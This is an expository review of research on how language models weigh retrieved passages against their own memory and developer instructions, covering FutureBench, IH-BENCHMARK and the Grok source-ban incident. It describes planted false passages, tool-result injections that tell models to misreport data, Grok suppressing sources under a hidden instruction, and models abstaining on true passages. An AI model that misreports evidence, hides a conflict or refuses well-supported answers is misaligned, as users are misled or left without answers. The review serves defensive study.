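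### Two early experiments that seemed to disagree

Jeripity Venkata's broader aim was to explain why earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions. He distinguishes three regimes. When a model sees a single document and nothing brings up its own answer, the quality of the document matters most. When the model sees both its own answer and a conflicting document, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the instruction states which source to use, the instruction dominates.

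Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* that models rely too much on memory. They trained T5 models, an early family of language models, to answer questions from passages, and replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany". On questions they had answered correctly before the change, models trained on the Natural Questions dataset gave the old answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on the NewsQA dataset up to 75%. The rates were highest for questions from the training data.

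Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Instead of changing a name, they had ChatGPT write a new passage in support of each false answer. One such passage made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and supplied a royal palace and a seat of government to go with it. When two passages both contradicted the model's memory, ChatGPT kept to its memory in only 3.7% of cases on the PopQA dataset, GPT-4 in 8.9% and PaLM 2 in 15.8%. (These figures are memorisation ratios, so they leave out "uncertain" answers.)

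Both experiments belong to the single-document situation in Jeripity Venkata's scheme, and he attributes their disagreement to how coherent the passages are. Changing one name in a passage leaves in place the details that fitted the old name. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the edited sentence gives London as the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

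The original papers support this explanation, though less neatly than Jeripity Venkata's summary suggests. He contrasts seven models in Longpre and colleagues, which kept to memory 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues' finding that models followed the passage 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues report no such average, and the 96% matches the result for ChatGPT on PopQA, while GPT-4 and PaLM 2 followed the passages less often. The two studies also used very different models. Longpre and colleagues trained theirs to answer these kinds of questions, partly on retrieved passages that did not always contain the answer. They found that worse retrieval during training led to more reliance on memory, so the training itself may have taught the models to disregard passages.

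The best evidence that coherence matters comes from Xie and colleagues, who gave the same models both name-swapped passages and newly written ones. The models tended to keep to memory when given the name-swapped passages and to follow the newly written ones. The consistent effect of fluent passages in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues also supports this. Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, but four of the five models followed his single false sentences at least 96% of the time, even though the sentences had little supporting detail. A passage therefore evidently doesn't need to be elaborate for a model to follow it over memory. It may be enough that nothing in the passage points back to the true answer.

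Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage that supported their memory alongside one that contradicted it. The memorisation ratio then rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4. They call this confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory. (Jeripity Venkata credits the finding to a different paper and treats it as a second contradiction in the literature, but both of the supposedly contradictory findings appear in Xie and colleagues.) With one passage on each side, however, a model with no preference would score 50%, so GPT-4 favoured its memory while ChatGPT slightly favoured the contradicting passage.

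A further test gives better evidence of bias in ChatGPT. When Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, down from 56.7% with the full passage. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. ChatGPT seems to have needed an argument for an unfamiliar answer but not for one already in its memory.

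The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 7B stuck with its answer from memory in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when the contradicting passage came first. If a developer changes an instruction while the search engine changes the order of the results, the developer could easily attribute the effect to the wrong change.

### Tasks that need both sources

Many real tasks call for both memory and a passage. For example, a reader who asks whether a new finding fits earlier research needs an answer that draws on both and mentions any conflict. Sun and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in which the correct response was to select both the model's own answer and the passage's. The prompt asked the model to combine its knowledge with the source, warned that the source was not always reliable, and allowed more than one choice.

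When the passage made a plausible contrary claim, four models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters selected exactly the right pair of answers at most 0.5% of the time. With implausible passages they did a little better, succeeding 6% to 14% of the time. This scoring is rather harsh, since the prompt never states outright that both answers are required, and a model that weighed the evidence and chose one answer would fail.

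In a second version, Sun and colleagues put both answers in the input as separate passages and asked for a response that reflected all the contexts, even if they contradicted each other. When the contrary passage was plausible, three of the models still selected both answers and no others in about 1% of cases or fewer. Asking a small model to take account of two sources therefore gives little assurance that it will report both. On a measure that gives partial credit for finding one of the answers, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 on the same task, about the same as the better small models.

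Sun and colleagues also tested whether more forceful instructions would help. They gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B three versions of each prompt, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". When Mistral had to answer from memory despite a plausible contrary passage, its accuracy was 18.5% with the weak wording, 15.3% with the neutral one and 23.1% with the strong one. When the passage also explained why its answer was right, accuracy was between 7.6% and 8.8% with all three wordings, so the explanation had a greater effect than the strength of the instruction. For OLMo2-7B, the strong wording cut average accuracy across all the tasks from 45.2% to 30.8%.

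These are small, fairly old models, and newer ones may handle emphasis better. The experiment still shows that naming a source and insisting on it are separate choices, and that insisting can backfire.

### A small model that no instruction rescued

A permissive instruction lets the model choose between its memory and the retrieved passages. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested such an instruction on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, using 200 questions and passages from a search of part of Wikipedia.

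| Prompt | Correct, all questions | Correct, answer in the passages |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer based on the provided context." | 12.0% | 27.1% |
| "Use context only if it helps; otherwise rely on your own knowledge." | 12.5% | 28.6% |
| Passages attached as reference material, no instruction | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| No passages | 19.5% | 37.1% |

The model's scores under the forced and permissive instructions differed by one question out of 200, and both were well below its score with no passages. Poor search results are part of the reason, since judging by the figures, the passages contained the answer for only about 70 of the questions. But even on those questions, the model did better without the passages.

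Pandey also tested models with passages chosen because they contained the answer. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 41.6% of the questions it could answer without them, and the 3B model failed on 45.6%. Passages from an ordinary search did not harm the 3B model significantly more. This suggests that much of the harm came from the presence of extra text, which the permissive instruction did not remove.

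Pandey ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. A full sentence containing the right name would count as wrong, and a passage may well encourage a model to write full sentences. But in the larger test, near misses of this kind made up only about 7% to 8% of the failures, so they probably don't explain most of the loss in accuracy. This model was more accurate without the passages than with any of the three ways of presenting them.

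## Does telling a model to check a passage protect it from false ones?

Asking a model to check a passage gives little protection when the model has nothing to check it against. The same prompt may also tell the model to prioritize the passage. Lai and Huang found that one such prompt made models much more likely to repeat false claims, even about events the models could describe correctly from memory.

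The FutureBench benchmark contains 3,629 English questions about dated news events. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. The true passage supports the correct answer, the false passage supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient passage leaves the question open. One question is whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the false passage names Julian Castro.

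The 1,827 older questions cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The 1,802 newer questions cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and of a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dates are only a rough guide to what a model knows, so Lai and Huang also tested the models without a passage. On the newer questions, the models then answered 1.3% to 10.0% correctly.

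### A check and a priority rule in one prompt

Lai and Huang call their two main prompts Baseline and Verify. In paraphrase, they differ as follows:

| | Baseline | Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Use both the passage and your own knowledge | Use the passage as the primary basis |
| Warning | The passage may be incomplete, irrelevant or incorrect | None |
| Check | None | Decide whether the passage is sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy |
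| If the sources disagree | Give the answer you believe is correct | Use your knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims |
| If the passage is inadequate | Answer from knowledge if you can, otherwise abstain | Abstain |

Verify therefore asks the model to check whether the passage is good enough to use and also gives it a priority rule for which source to follow if sources disagree. A developer can include either instruction alone.

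A well-written false passage can also pass the steps of the check in Verify. For example, a false news report that names Julian Castro is relevant to the question, contains an answer and does not contradict itself. Once the model accepts the report, the priority rule favours Castro over Becerra.

### Older events: more false answers and fewer true ones

On the older questions, all five models gave the planted answer more often under Verify than under Baseline. When the passage was true, they also gave the correct answer less often under Verify.

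| Model | Adoption, Baseline | Adoption, Verify | True-passage accuracy, Baseline | True-passage accuracy, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

The paired counts for o4-mini leave no real doubt about the direction. Of 1,825 questions with complete results, 976 switched to the planted answer under Verify and 6 switched away from it, so

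change = 100 × (976 − 6) ÷ 1,825 = 53.2 points

The model gave the planted answer to another 612 questions under both prompts and to 231 under neither. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to produce a ratio of more than 160 to 1.

Many of these switches replaced correct answers. Of the 976 questions, o4-mini had answered 707 correctly under Baseline, despite the false passage. On questions it could answer without any passage, its override rate rose from 21.9% to about 82%. GPT-5.1's rose from 33.1% to about 70%. The other three models' override rates were already above 60% under Baseline, so they had less room to rise.

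The losses on true passages came mostly from abstention. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers when Verify replaced Baseline, 536 of them because it declined to answer. Sometimes a model abstained on a true passage and accepted a false one for the same question. Asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini under Verify abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but accepted a false passage about a "Freedom First Caucus".

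The way Gemini wrote the passages may partly explain why the check rejected true passages and let false ones through. On the newer events, which the models had almost no memory of, four of the six still took the answer from false passages more often than from true ones under Baseline. The false passages may have stated their answers more plainly. Lai and Huang's automatic filter required a true passage to contain the correct answer, but it couldn't confirm that the passage supported that answer. When the support was missing, a model could fill the gap from memory under Baseline but was supposed to abstain under Verify.

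Gemini both wrote the false claims and judged the models' answers, which is a potential problem. GPT-5.1 agreed with Gemini's judgments on 92.0% of a sample of 200 answers and on 99.4% of another set of 6,314. The two judges could share a bias, and no person checked the labels. Still, labeling errors as rare as these disagreements could hardly account for a rise of 53 points.

The checking may have been rather shallow. Verify included an instruction to think step by step but allowed only a final answer in the output, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had nowhere to write the steps. That can't explain the result for o4-mini, which reasons before answering and had the largest rise. Lai and Huang followed up on 31 newer questions where Verify had displaced a correct answer, asking o4-mini to state what it knew and compare it with the passage. It still gave the false answer in 27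 cases, without mentioning its earlier answer or any conflict.

### Newer events: abstention instead of resistance

Verify had much more varied effects on the newer questions.

| Model | Adoption, Baseline | Adoption, Verify | True-passage accuracy, Baseline | True-passage accuracy, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
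| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Most of the models adopted nearly all the planted answers even under Baseline. This makes sense, since telling a model to give the answer it believes is correct does little to help if it has no prior belief about the event. Verify had few correct answers to displace, so its main possible effect was to increase abstentions.

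Three models adopted the planted answer less often because they abstained more. Claude stopped giving the planted answer on 247 questions, but it answered only four of them correctly and abstained on the other 243. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from true passages under Baseline. Claude became more reluctant to answer in general and showed little sign of being able to tell false passages from true ones.

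On the newer questions, only o4-mini adopted more planted answers under Verify, switching to the planted answer on 251 questions and away from it on 5. It adopted 94.2% of planted answers, almost the same as the 94.8% under a prompt that told it to use only the passage.

### Separating the check from the priority rule

To find out which part of Verify was responsible, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. Passage-first tells the model to prefer the passage in a conflict, without asking it to check the passage. Soft tells the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge, and to prefer its knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The table gives adoption rates.

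| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

Every model had its highest adoption rate under Passage-first and a lower one under Verify. This suggests that the priority rule causes the harm and the check reduces it. For Llama, adoption rose 6.0 points from Baseline to Passage-first, then fell 17.5 points under Verify, ending below Baseline. For o4-mini, it rose 15.1 points and then fell only 1.8.

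The separation is imperfect, as Lai and Huang acknowledge, because the prompts differ in more than these two features. When a passage is inadequate, Passage-first lets the model fall back on its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to abstain. Some of the apparent benefit of checking could come from this difference. Unlike Passage-first, Baseline also includes a warning that the passage may be incorrect.

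Lai and Huang tried two other checking prompts, but only on o4-mini. One asked the model to check the passage, then answer from it if it was reliable and from its own knowledge if not. The other let the model choose between the passage, its own knowledge and abstention. Neither gave the passage unconditional priority, yet adoption was 89.5% and 93.0%, both above Baseline's 82.3%. A check may therefore raise adoption by itself if the model judges a false passage reliable.

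The four-prompt comparison also covers only recent events, about which models know little. The harm from Verify was by far the largest on the older questions, but Lai and Huang did not run Passage-first on those, so any estimate of how much of that harm came from the priority rule is an inference.

The size of the effect in a current model is also hard to guess. The six models differ widely, and developers have released considerably stronger ones since the newest of them, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025.

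### Warning the model instead

Lai and Huang also tested an Adversarial-Aware prompt, which warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge if the two conflict. On the older questions, the prompt lowered adoption below Baseline in all five models, while accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. GPT-5.1's override rate fell from 33.1% to 12.9%.

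The Adversarial-Aware prompt also recovered most of the correct answers lost under Verify. GPT-5.1 had switched from a correct answer to the planted one on 552 questions, and it answered 546 of these correctly under Adversarial-Aware. o4-mini recovered 611 of 707, and recovery across the five models ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%. Much of this is to be expected, because each model had answered these questions correctly under Baseline, which also favours the model's own knowledge. The fall in adoption of planted answers below the Baseline level is better evidence that the new wording had an effect beyond Baseline's.

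On the 902 newest questions, Lai and Huang tried the prompt only on o4-mini. Adoption fell from 82.3% under Baseline to 75.2%, and accuracy on true passages dropped by 2.5 points, the same loss as under Verify. Soft lowered adoption further, to 69.0%, but Lai and Huang never ran it on true passages, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown.

FutureBench probably understates the downside of favouring memory over retrieved sources, because its older questions cover settled events rather than facts that change, such as the number of Saturn's known moons.

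A warning also works much less well in some models. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) told five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to treat the passage as possibly misleading and to prefer the factually correct answer. On three sets of questions with false passages, the models gave the passage's answer 57.9% of the time and the correct one 25.8% of the time. On one set, Qwen2.5-14B answered 92.8% of the questions correctly without a passage and 36.0% with a false passage and the warning. Lai and Huang stated more bluntly that the model's own knowledge takes precedence, which may explain part of the difference. But even with their wording, GPT-4.1 mini gave the planted answer on 53.5% of the older questions it could answer by itself.

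### When the model has other records to check against

In FutureBench, the model sees a single passage with no named source and can't look anything up. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests a setting where checking has a better chance of working. GPT-5.4 acts as a search agent on 100 research tasks, such as finding which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but the agent can work it out by combining certificates, shipping records and similar records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The experimenters then add one document, such as a trade review, that names the wrong supplier outright.

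That single document cut the number of correct answers from 81 to 12. With a general instruction to verify the answer and keep searching, the agent got 28 correct. With a more specific instruction, it got 67. The specific instruction warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to follow the underlying records if a summary disagreed with them. A stricter version that required at least two independent records led to 64 correct answers.

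Asking the agent to check therefore helped somewhat, but giving it a rule about which evidence to prioritise helped far more. The rule here ranks one kind of document above another, whereas the rules in FutureBench rank the passage against the model's memory. The rule also closely matches the test, because the experimenters knew that the false claim would be in a summary. They describe these prompts as probes of what the agent can recover, not as defences. The agent was evidently capable of the reasoning, since it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly despite the false document when it had all the records in its input at once.

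### Why a fixed priority rule fails somewhere

Both "trust the passage" and "trust your knowledge" settle a conflict before anyone knows which source is right. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that every such rule must do badly in some deployments. They score a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If π is the share of retrieved contexts that are right, the average score of a fixed rule is

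score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

This is a straight line in π. The line slopes steeply upward for a rule that does well on right contexts and badly on wrong ones, and it is flat for a rule that ignores the context. Someone who knew π could choose the best rule for that value, so the best achievable score is never below any of these lines.

Pham and Tran tested this with questions about facts in Wikidata, keeping each question the same and changing only the facts in the context. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 70.5 on right contexts and −63.9 on wrong ones. With Astute RAG, a method that starts from what the model remembers, it scored 40.1 and −8.4. If half of the contexts are right, the overall score would be about 3 for the plain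 prompt and 16 for Astute RAG. If nine in ten are right, the scores would be about 57 and 35. Astute RAG scores higher only when fewer than about 65% of the contexts are right.

On FutureBench's older questions, Verify did worse than Baseline on both true and false passages, so it would not be worth using whatever the share of false passages. On the newer questions, Verify reduced Claude's rate of planted answers by 10.7 points but lowered its accuracy on true passages by 15.6 points. If all of these changes were abstentions, then by the same arithmetic Verify would be worth using for Claude only when roughly 60% or more of the passages were false.

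Measuring how strongly a passage disagrees with the model's own knowledge doesn't protect against false passages either. Pham and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that gives a passage more weight the more it shifts the model's predicted next word. When Llama 3.1 8B was given a wrong passage, the average weight was nearly the same whether the model had the right answer on its own (0.375) or a wrong one (0.367).

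Their alternative combines an estimate of how reliable the contexts are in general with evidence about each question:

1. In a separate step before answering, the model writes short notes on what it knows that bears on the question. It does this six times, since a fact that appears in every run is more likely to be real knowledge.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a phrase such as "I believe".
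3. The model reads the question, the context and the notes, and reports separately what the context says and what it knows.
4. A trained selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is correct, adjusts it for π, and gives the best one only if its probability is above one half.

The operator sets π for the whole deployment. For an answer that comes from the context, the adjustment is

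new odds = old odds × [π ÷ (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the share of right contexts in the selector's training data, 0.25. Suppose the selector gives such an answer a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5. If the operator expects only one context in ten to be right, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to 0.33, so the system won't give that answer. If the operator expects half to be right, the probability rises to 0.82.

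With π at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen across all types of context, against 29.4 for the best existing method. The notes mattered most. With the plain prompt, which already said that neither source was automatically authoritative, Qwen correctly answered only 8.2% of the questions it could answer alone when it was given a wrong context. With the notes, it correctly answered 67.0% of them. Allowing a model to use its memory evidently helps much less than having it write down what it knows first. Lai and Huang found no such benefit from asking o4-mini to settle on its own answer before reading the passage, but they tested this only on the newest events, which it knew little about.

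The system's results are weaker on other data. On ClashEval, a set of questions in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts, it tied with Astute RAG when both used Qwen. With Llama, it lost to a method that does not use the document. On questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0 against 11.4 for the plain prompt. Raising π to 0.99 increased its score to 8.8. Pham and Tran recommend a π of 0.9 or more for curated sources and for subjects where the model's memory is likely to be out of date, such as statutes, prices and news. The operator has to judge this in advance, because Pham and Tran do not yet have a method for estimating π from ordinary, unlabelled questions.

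## What happens when instructions dictate what the model should say?

Besides ranking the sources, a developer can dictate part of the answer in advance. The answer can then differ from the retrieved text even if the model has read that text correctly.

Suppose the planetarium's archive returns a 2025 fact sheet that lists 274 moons for Saturn. Four kinds of instruction could keep the model from giving the visitor that number.

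| Instruction | Invented example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A statement to make | "Tell visitors that Saturn has 146 moons." | The model gives the developer's figure, perhaps with the fact sheet as its citation |
| A source or claim to ignore | "Ignore anything that gives Saturn more than 200 moons." | The model drops the fact sheet and answers from whatever is left |
| A phrase for missing evidence | "If the archive has no answer, reply: Our archive doesn't cover that." | The model uses the phrase although the fact sheet has the answer, or without searching |
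| A limit on length or form | "Answer with a number only." | The model leaves out the date, the source and any conflicting figure |

Each of these instructions can be reasonable, since the developer may have a newer figure than the archive does or good reason to distrust a source. But the visitor usually can't see the instruction, and it stays the same when the evidence changes.

### Statements that contradict the documents

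An experimenter measuring the effect of a prescribed statement would need three different answers to the same question, one in the system prompt, one in the document and one in the model's memory. If the system prompt prescribed 412 moons, the fact sheet gave 391 and the model remembered 146, the experimenter could tell from the number in the reply which source it came from. They would also run the questions without the prescribed statement, and record whether the model ever mentioned the fact sheet's figure.

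No published experiment appears to test what happens when a developer's instruction contradicts a retrieved document. Research on conflicts in retrieval has mostly studied other kinds. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes conflicts between memory and retrieved evidence, between two passages, and between different kinds of source, such as text and a database of linked facts. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) covers conflicts among retrieved documents but not conflicts with memory. Neither paper's categories include conflicts between instructions and documents.

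The nearest evidence comes from *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer. They tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions of different rank. In some, a user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In others, the user sets an ordinary task, and a tool result contains an instruction that would interfere with it. In one group of these tests, that instruction is to misrepresent the information the tool has just returned. On average, the models resisted it only 45.4% of the time.

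Many models will therefore misreport a text they have just read if the input instructs them to. But here the instruction came from a tool result, which has the lowest priority. Models might obey a developer's instruction more often because it has much higher priority, though they might also refuse more often if it openly asks them to deceive the user. The benchmark doesn't test either possibility, because its system prompts never tell the model to contradict a document.

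Developers have a good deal of control over a model's stance. When system prompts forbade disparaging a brand, models followed them over users' requests 96.4% of the time. When system prompts required models to include specified details from a tool's records, they complied only 68.7% of the time. A shop's AI assistant may thus be better at avoiding criticism of a product than at reporting everything in the product's file.

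### Sources the model must ignore

A developer can try to keep a model away from a source by forbidding the tool that fetches it, but models don't always obey. When the system prompt in IH-BENCHMARK banned all tool calls and the user's request invited one, the models complied with the ban 53.2% of the time on average. Compliance rose to 89.5% when the ban covered only one particular tool.

The alternative is to let the search run and tell the model to disregard some of the results. In February 2025, the system prompt of Grok 3, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). An X user had asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when sourcing an answer, according to *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk "Spread Misinformation"* (Jackson, 2025). VentureBeat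 traced screenshots of the instruction to an X user called Wyatt Walls, whose post of 23 February, reproduced by the Latin Times, shows the line in the part of the prompt that returns search results.

The screenshots alone would be weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent instructions when a user asks for them. But Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it because they thought it would help, and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. In a separate post, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also denied that Musk was involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and The Decoder (2025) quotes Babuschkin calling it "obviously not in line with our values".

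There is less evidence about how the instruction affected Grok's answers. Users asked Grok, "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?", with its reasoning visible, and reported that the reasoning referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Trump or Musk. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once. By that Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again. The timing is consistent with the instruction having caused the omission, but nobody published a count of answers before and after. The instruction itself concerned sources and didn't forbid either name, so if the reports are accurate, Grok treated it as a broader restriction on what it could say.

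This kind of ban is hard to detect from the answer. Suppose a search returns ten articles, of which six name Musk or Trump and four name other people. A model that drops the six can still summarize the other four accurately and cite each one correctly. A reader who checked every citation would find nothing wrong, because the error is in which articles the model left out. The ban also filters articles by their conclusion regardless of quality, so it would remove a careful study that reached the forbidden conclusion but keep a careless blog post about somebody else.

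Later that year xAI tried a broader and softer rule. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July 2025 that Grok's new instructions told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. This rule doesn't remove any source, and some caution about opinion pieces is reasonable. But the model has to decide which sentences in a news report are viewpoints, and the rule doesn't distinguish well-supported viewpoints from poorly supported ones. The users' complaints of a political tilt also don't measure the rule's effect, and xAI may have changed other things at the same time.

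### When stricter wording helps

If a model disregards an instruction, the developer's natural response is to word it more strictly. McCauley and colleagues tested this with 99 sets of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, each written at three levels of strictness:

1. The system prompt states the rule, such as a ban on a certain word.
2. It adds clauses that close loopholes, and tells the model to ignore attempts to override the rule.
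3. It also prescribes a refusal for the model to give when a user asks it to break the rule.

In each case the user directly asked the model to break the rule. The table shows how often the models complied, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule with set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
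| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Reinforcing the rule clearly helped, and it helped the weaker models most. The experiment added all the clauses together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

To pass the third and strictest level, a model had to keep the rule and also give the prescribed refusal. A model that avoided the forbidden word but declined in its own words would pass the second level and fail the third. DeepSeek's drop from 88.6% to 41.1% may therefore come largely from refusals in the wrong form. McCauley and colleagues point out that the lower average at the strictest level doesn't establish that models broke the original rule more often. It does show that asking for an exact response adds a second demand,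 which some models often fail to meet.

"Compliance" here means following the higher-ranking instruction. It does not necessarily imply accuracy, since most of the rules concern things like wording, topics and permitted actions. A model with a perfect score might follow a rule that hid good evidence just as closely, and in the Grok case greater compliance would have made the answers worse.

Stricter wording had a steadier effect on whether models resisted instructions hidden in tool results. With no warning in the system prompt, the models resisted an average of 63.4% of the time. A brief instruction to treat tool outputs as untrusted raised the average to 69.3%, and a detailed warning raised it to 76.2%. The effect again varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova to only 35.2%. Claude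 Opus 4.6 resisted every time, with or without a warning.

Models told to distrust tool outputs were mostly able to use the facts in them while disregarding planted instructions. McCauley and colleagues examined 10,000 answers that had passed and found that 79.0% fully completed the user's task and another 16.8% substantially completed it. However, the sample mixed all three levels of warning, so a small loss of information under the strongest warning could have gone unnoticed.

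### Set phrases and short answers

Developers often give a model a sentence to use when the evidence is missing, so that it doesn't answer from memory. A model told to answer only from retrieved sources has no good response to an empty search unless it is also allowed to decline.

The phrase can be false, though. "Our archive doesn't cover that" is a claim about the whole archive, while the model has seen at most a few search results. If it never searched, it has no basis for the claim. A fixed phrase also works badly when the evidence is partial. If the archive returned only a fact sheet from 2019, the most useful reply would give the old figure with its date, but an instruction to either answer or decline doesn't allow that.

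Permission to decline removes some wrong answers and some right ones, so its value depends on the cost of an error. Take the scoring that Pham and Tran use, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so the model should decline when p is below one half. If a wrong answer costs 3 points instead of 1, the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, and the model should decline unless p is above three quarters. On a test that counts only correct answers, declining never helps.

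Suppose that adding "say you don't know if you are unsure" to a prompt turns 12 wrong answers and 5 right ones out of 100 into abstentions. Accuracy falls by 5 points, but a score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer rises by 7, or by 31 if each wrong answer loses 3 points. Reporting only accuracy would make the instruction look harmful, while reporting only wrong answers would hide the 5 right answers lost. The loss can be larger in practice, as it was when GPT-5.1 abstained on true passages under FutureBench's Verify prompt, although that prompt also changed which source took priority.

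Limits on length work differently, because the model has to choose what to leave out. In the planetarium, "Answer with a number only" produces "274" whether the archive's sources agree or one of them gives 146. The number may match a source, but the visitor can't tell whether the sources disagreed or which one the model followed.

Requiring short answers also makes it harder for a model to correct a mistaken question. If a visitor asks in which year Neptune overtook Saturn as the planet with the most moons, a good answer has to reject the premise, because Neptune never did. A model told to reply with only a year can't do that. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An instruction to give only a date would work against such guidance.

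Asking for shorter answers could also reduce unsupported claims. Tao and colleagues found that statements without support in the context tended to come late in an answer, so stopping earlier might cut off some of what models add from memory. But they studied answers of ordinary length. A model told to be brief may write a different answer, and could drop the evidence while keeping the unsupported conclusion. Testing this would require varying only the length limit and counting both the unsupported statements and the missing qualifications in each answer.

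### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Authority runs from root, the part of the Spec that nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines, which are weak defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

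The hierarchy ranks instructions, and a fact sheet is not an instruction. OpenAI's description of 596 test prompts for the Spec quotes a clause under which the model should follow all applicable instructions "except for those that conflict with a higher-authority instruction". Under that clause, retrieved evidence doesn't cancel a developer's instruction, however strong the evidence is.

Evidence matters under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec because honesty and transparency are one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. According to the same article, developers direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. On this description, a developer may ask for short answers or restrict a chatbot to astronomy. But an instruction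 to give 146 moons as the current count, when the model has just read a different number in a fact sheet, would conflict with honesty, even though the developer's instructions have more authority than the fact sheet. A ban on certain sources is harder to judge, because each sentence in the resulting answer may be true.

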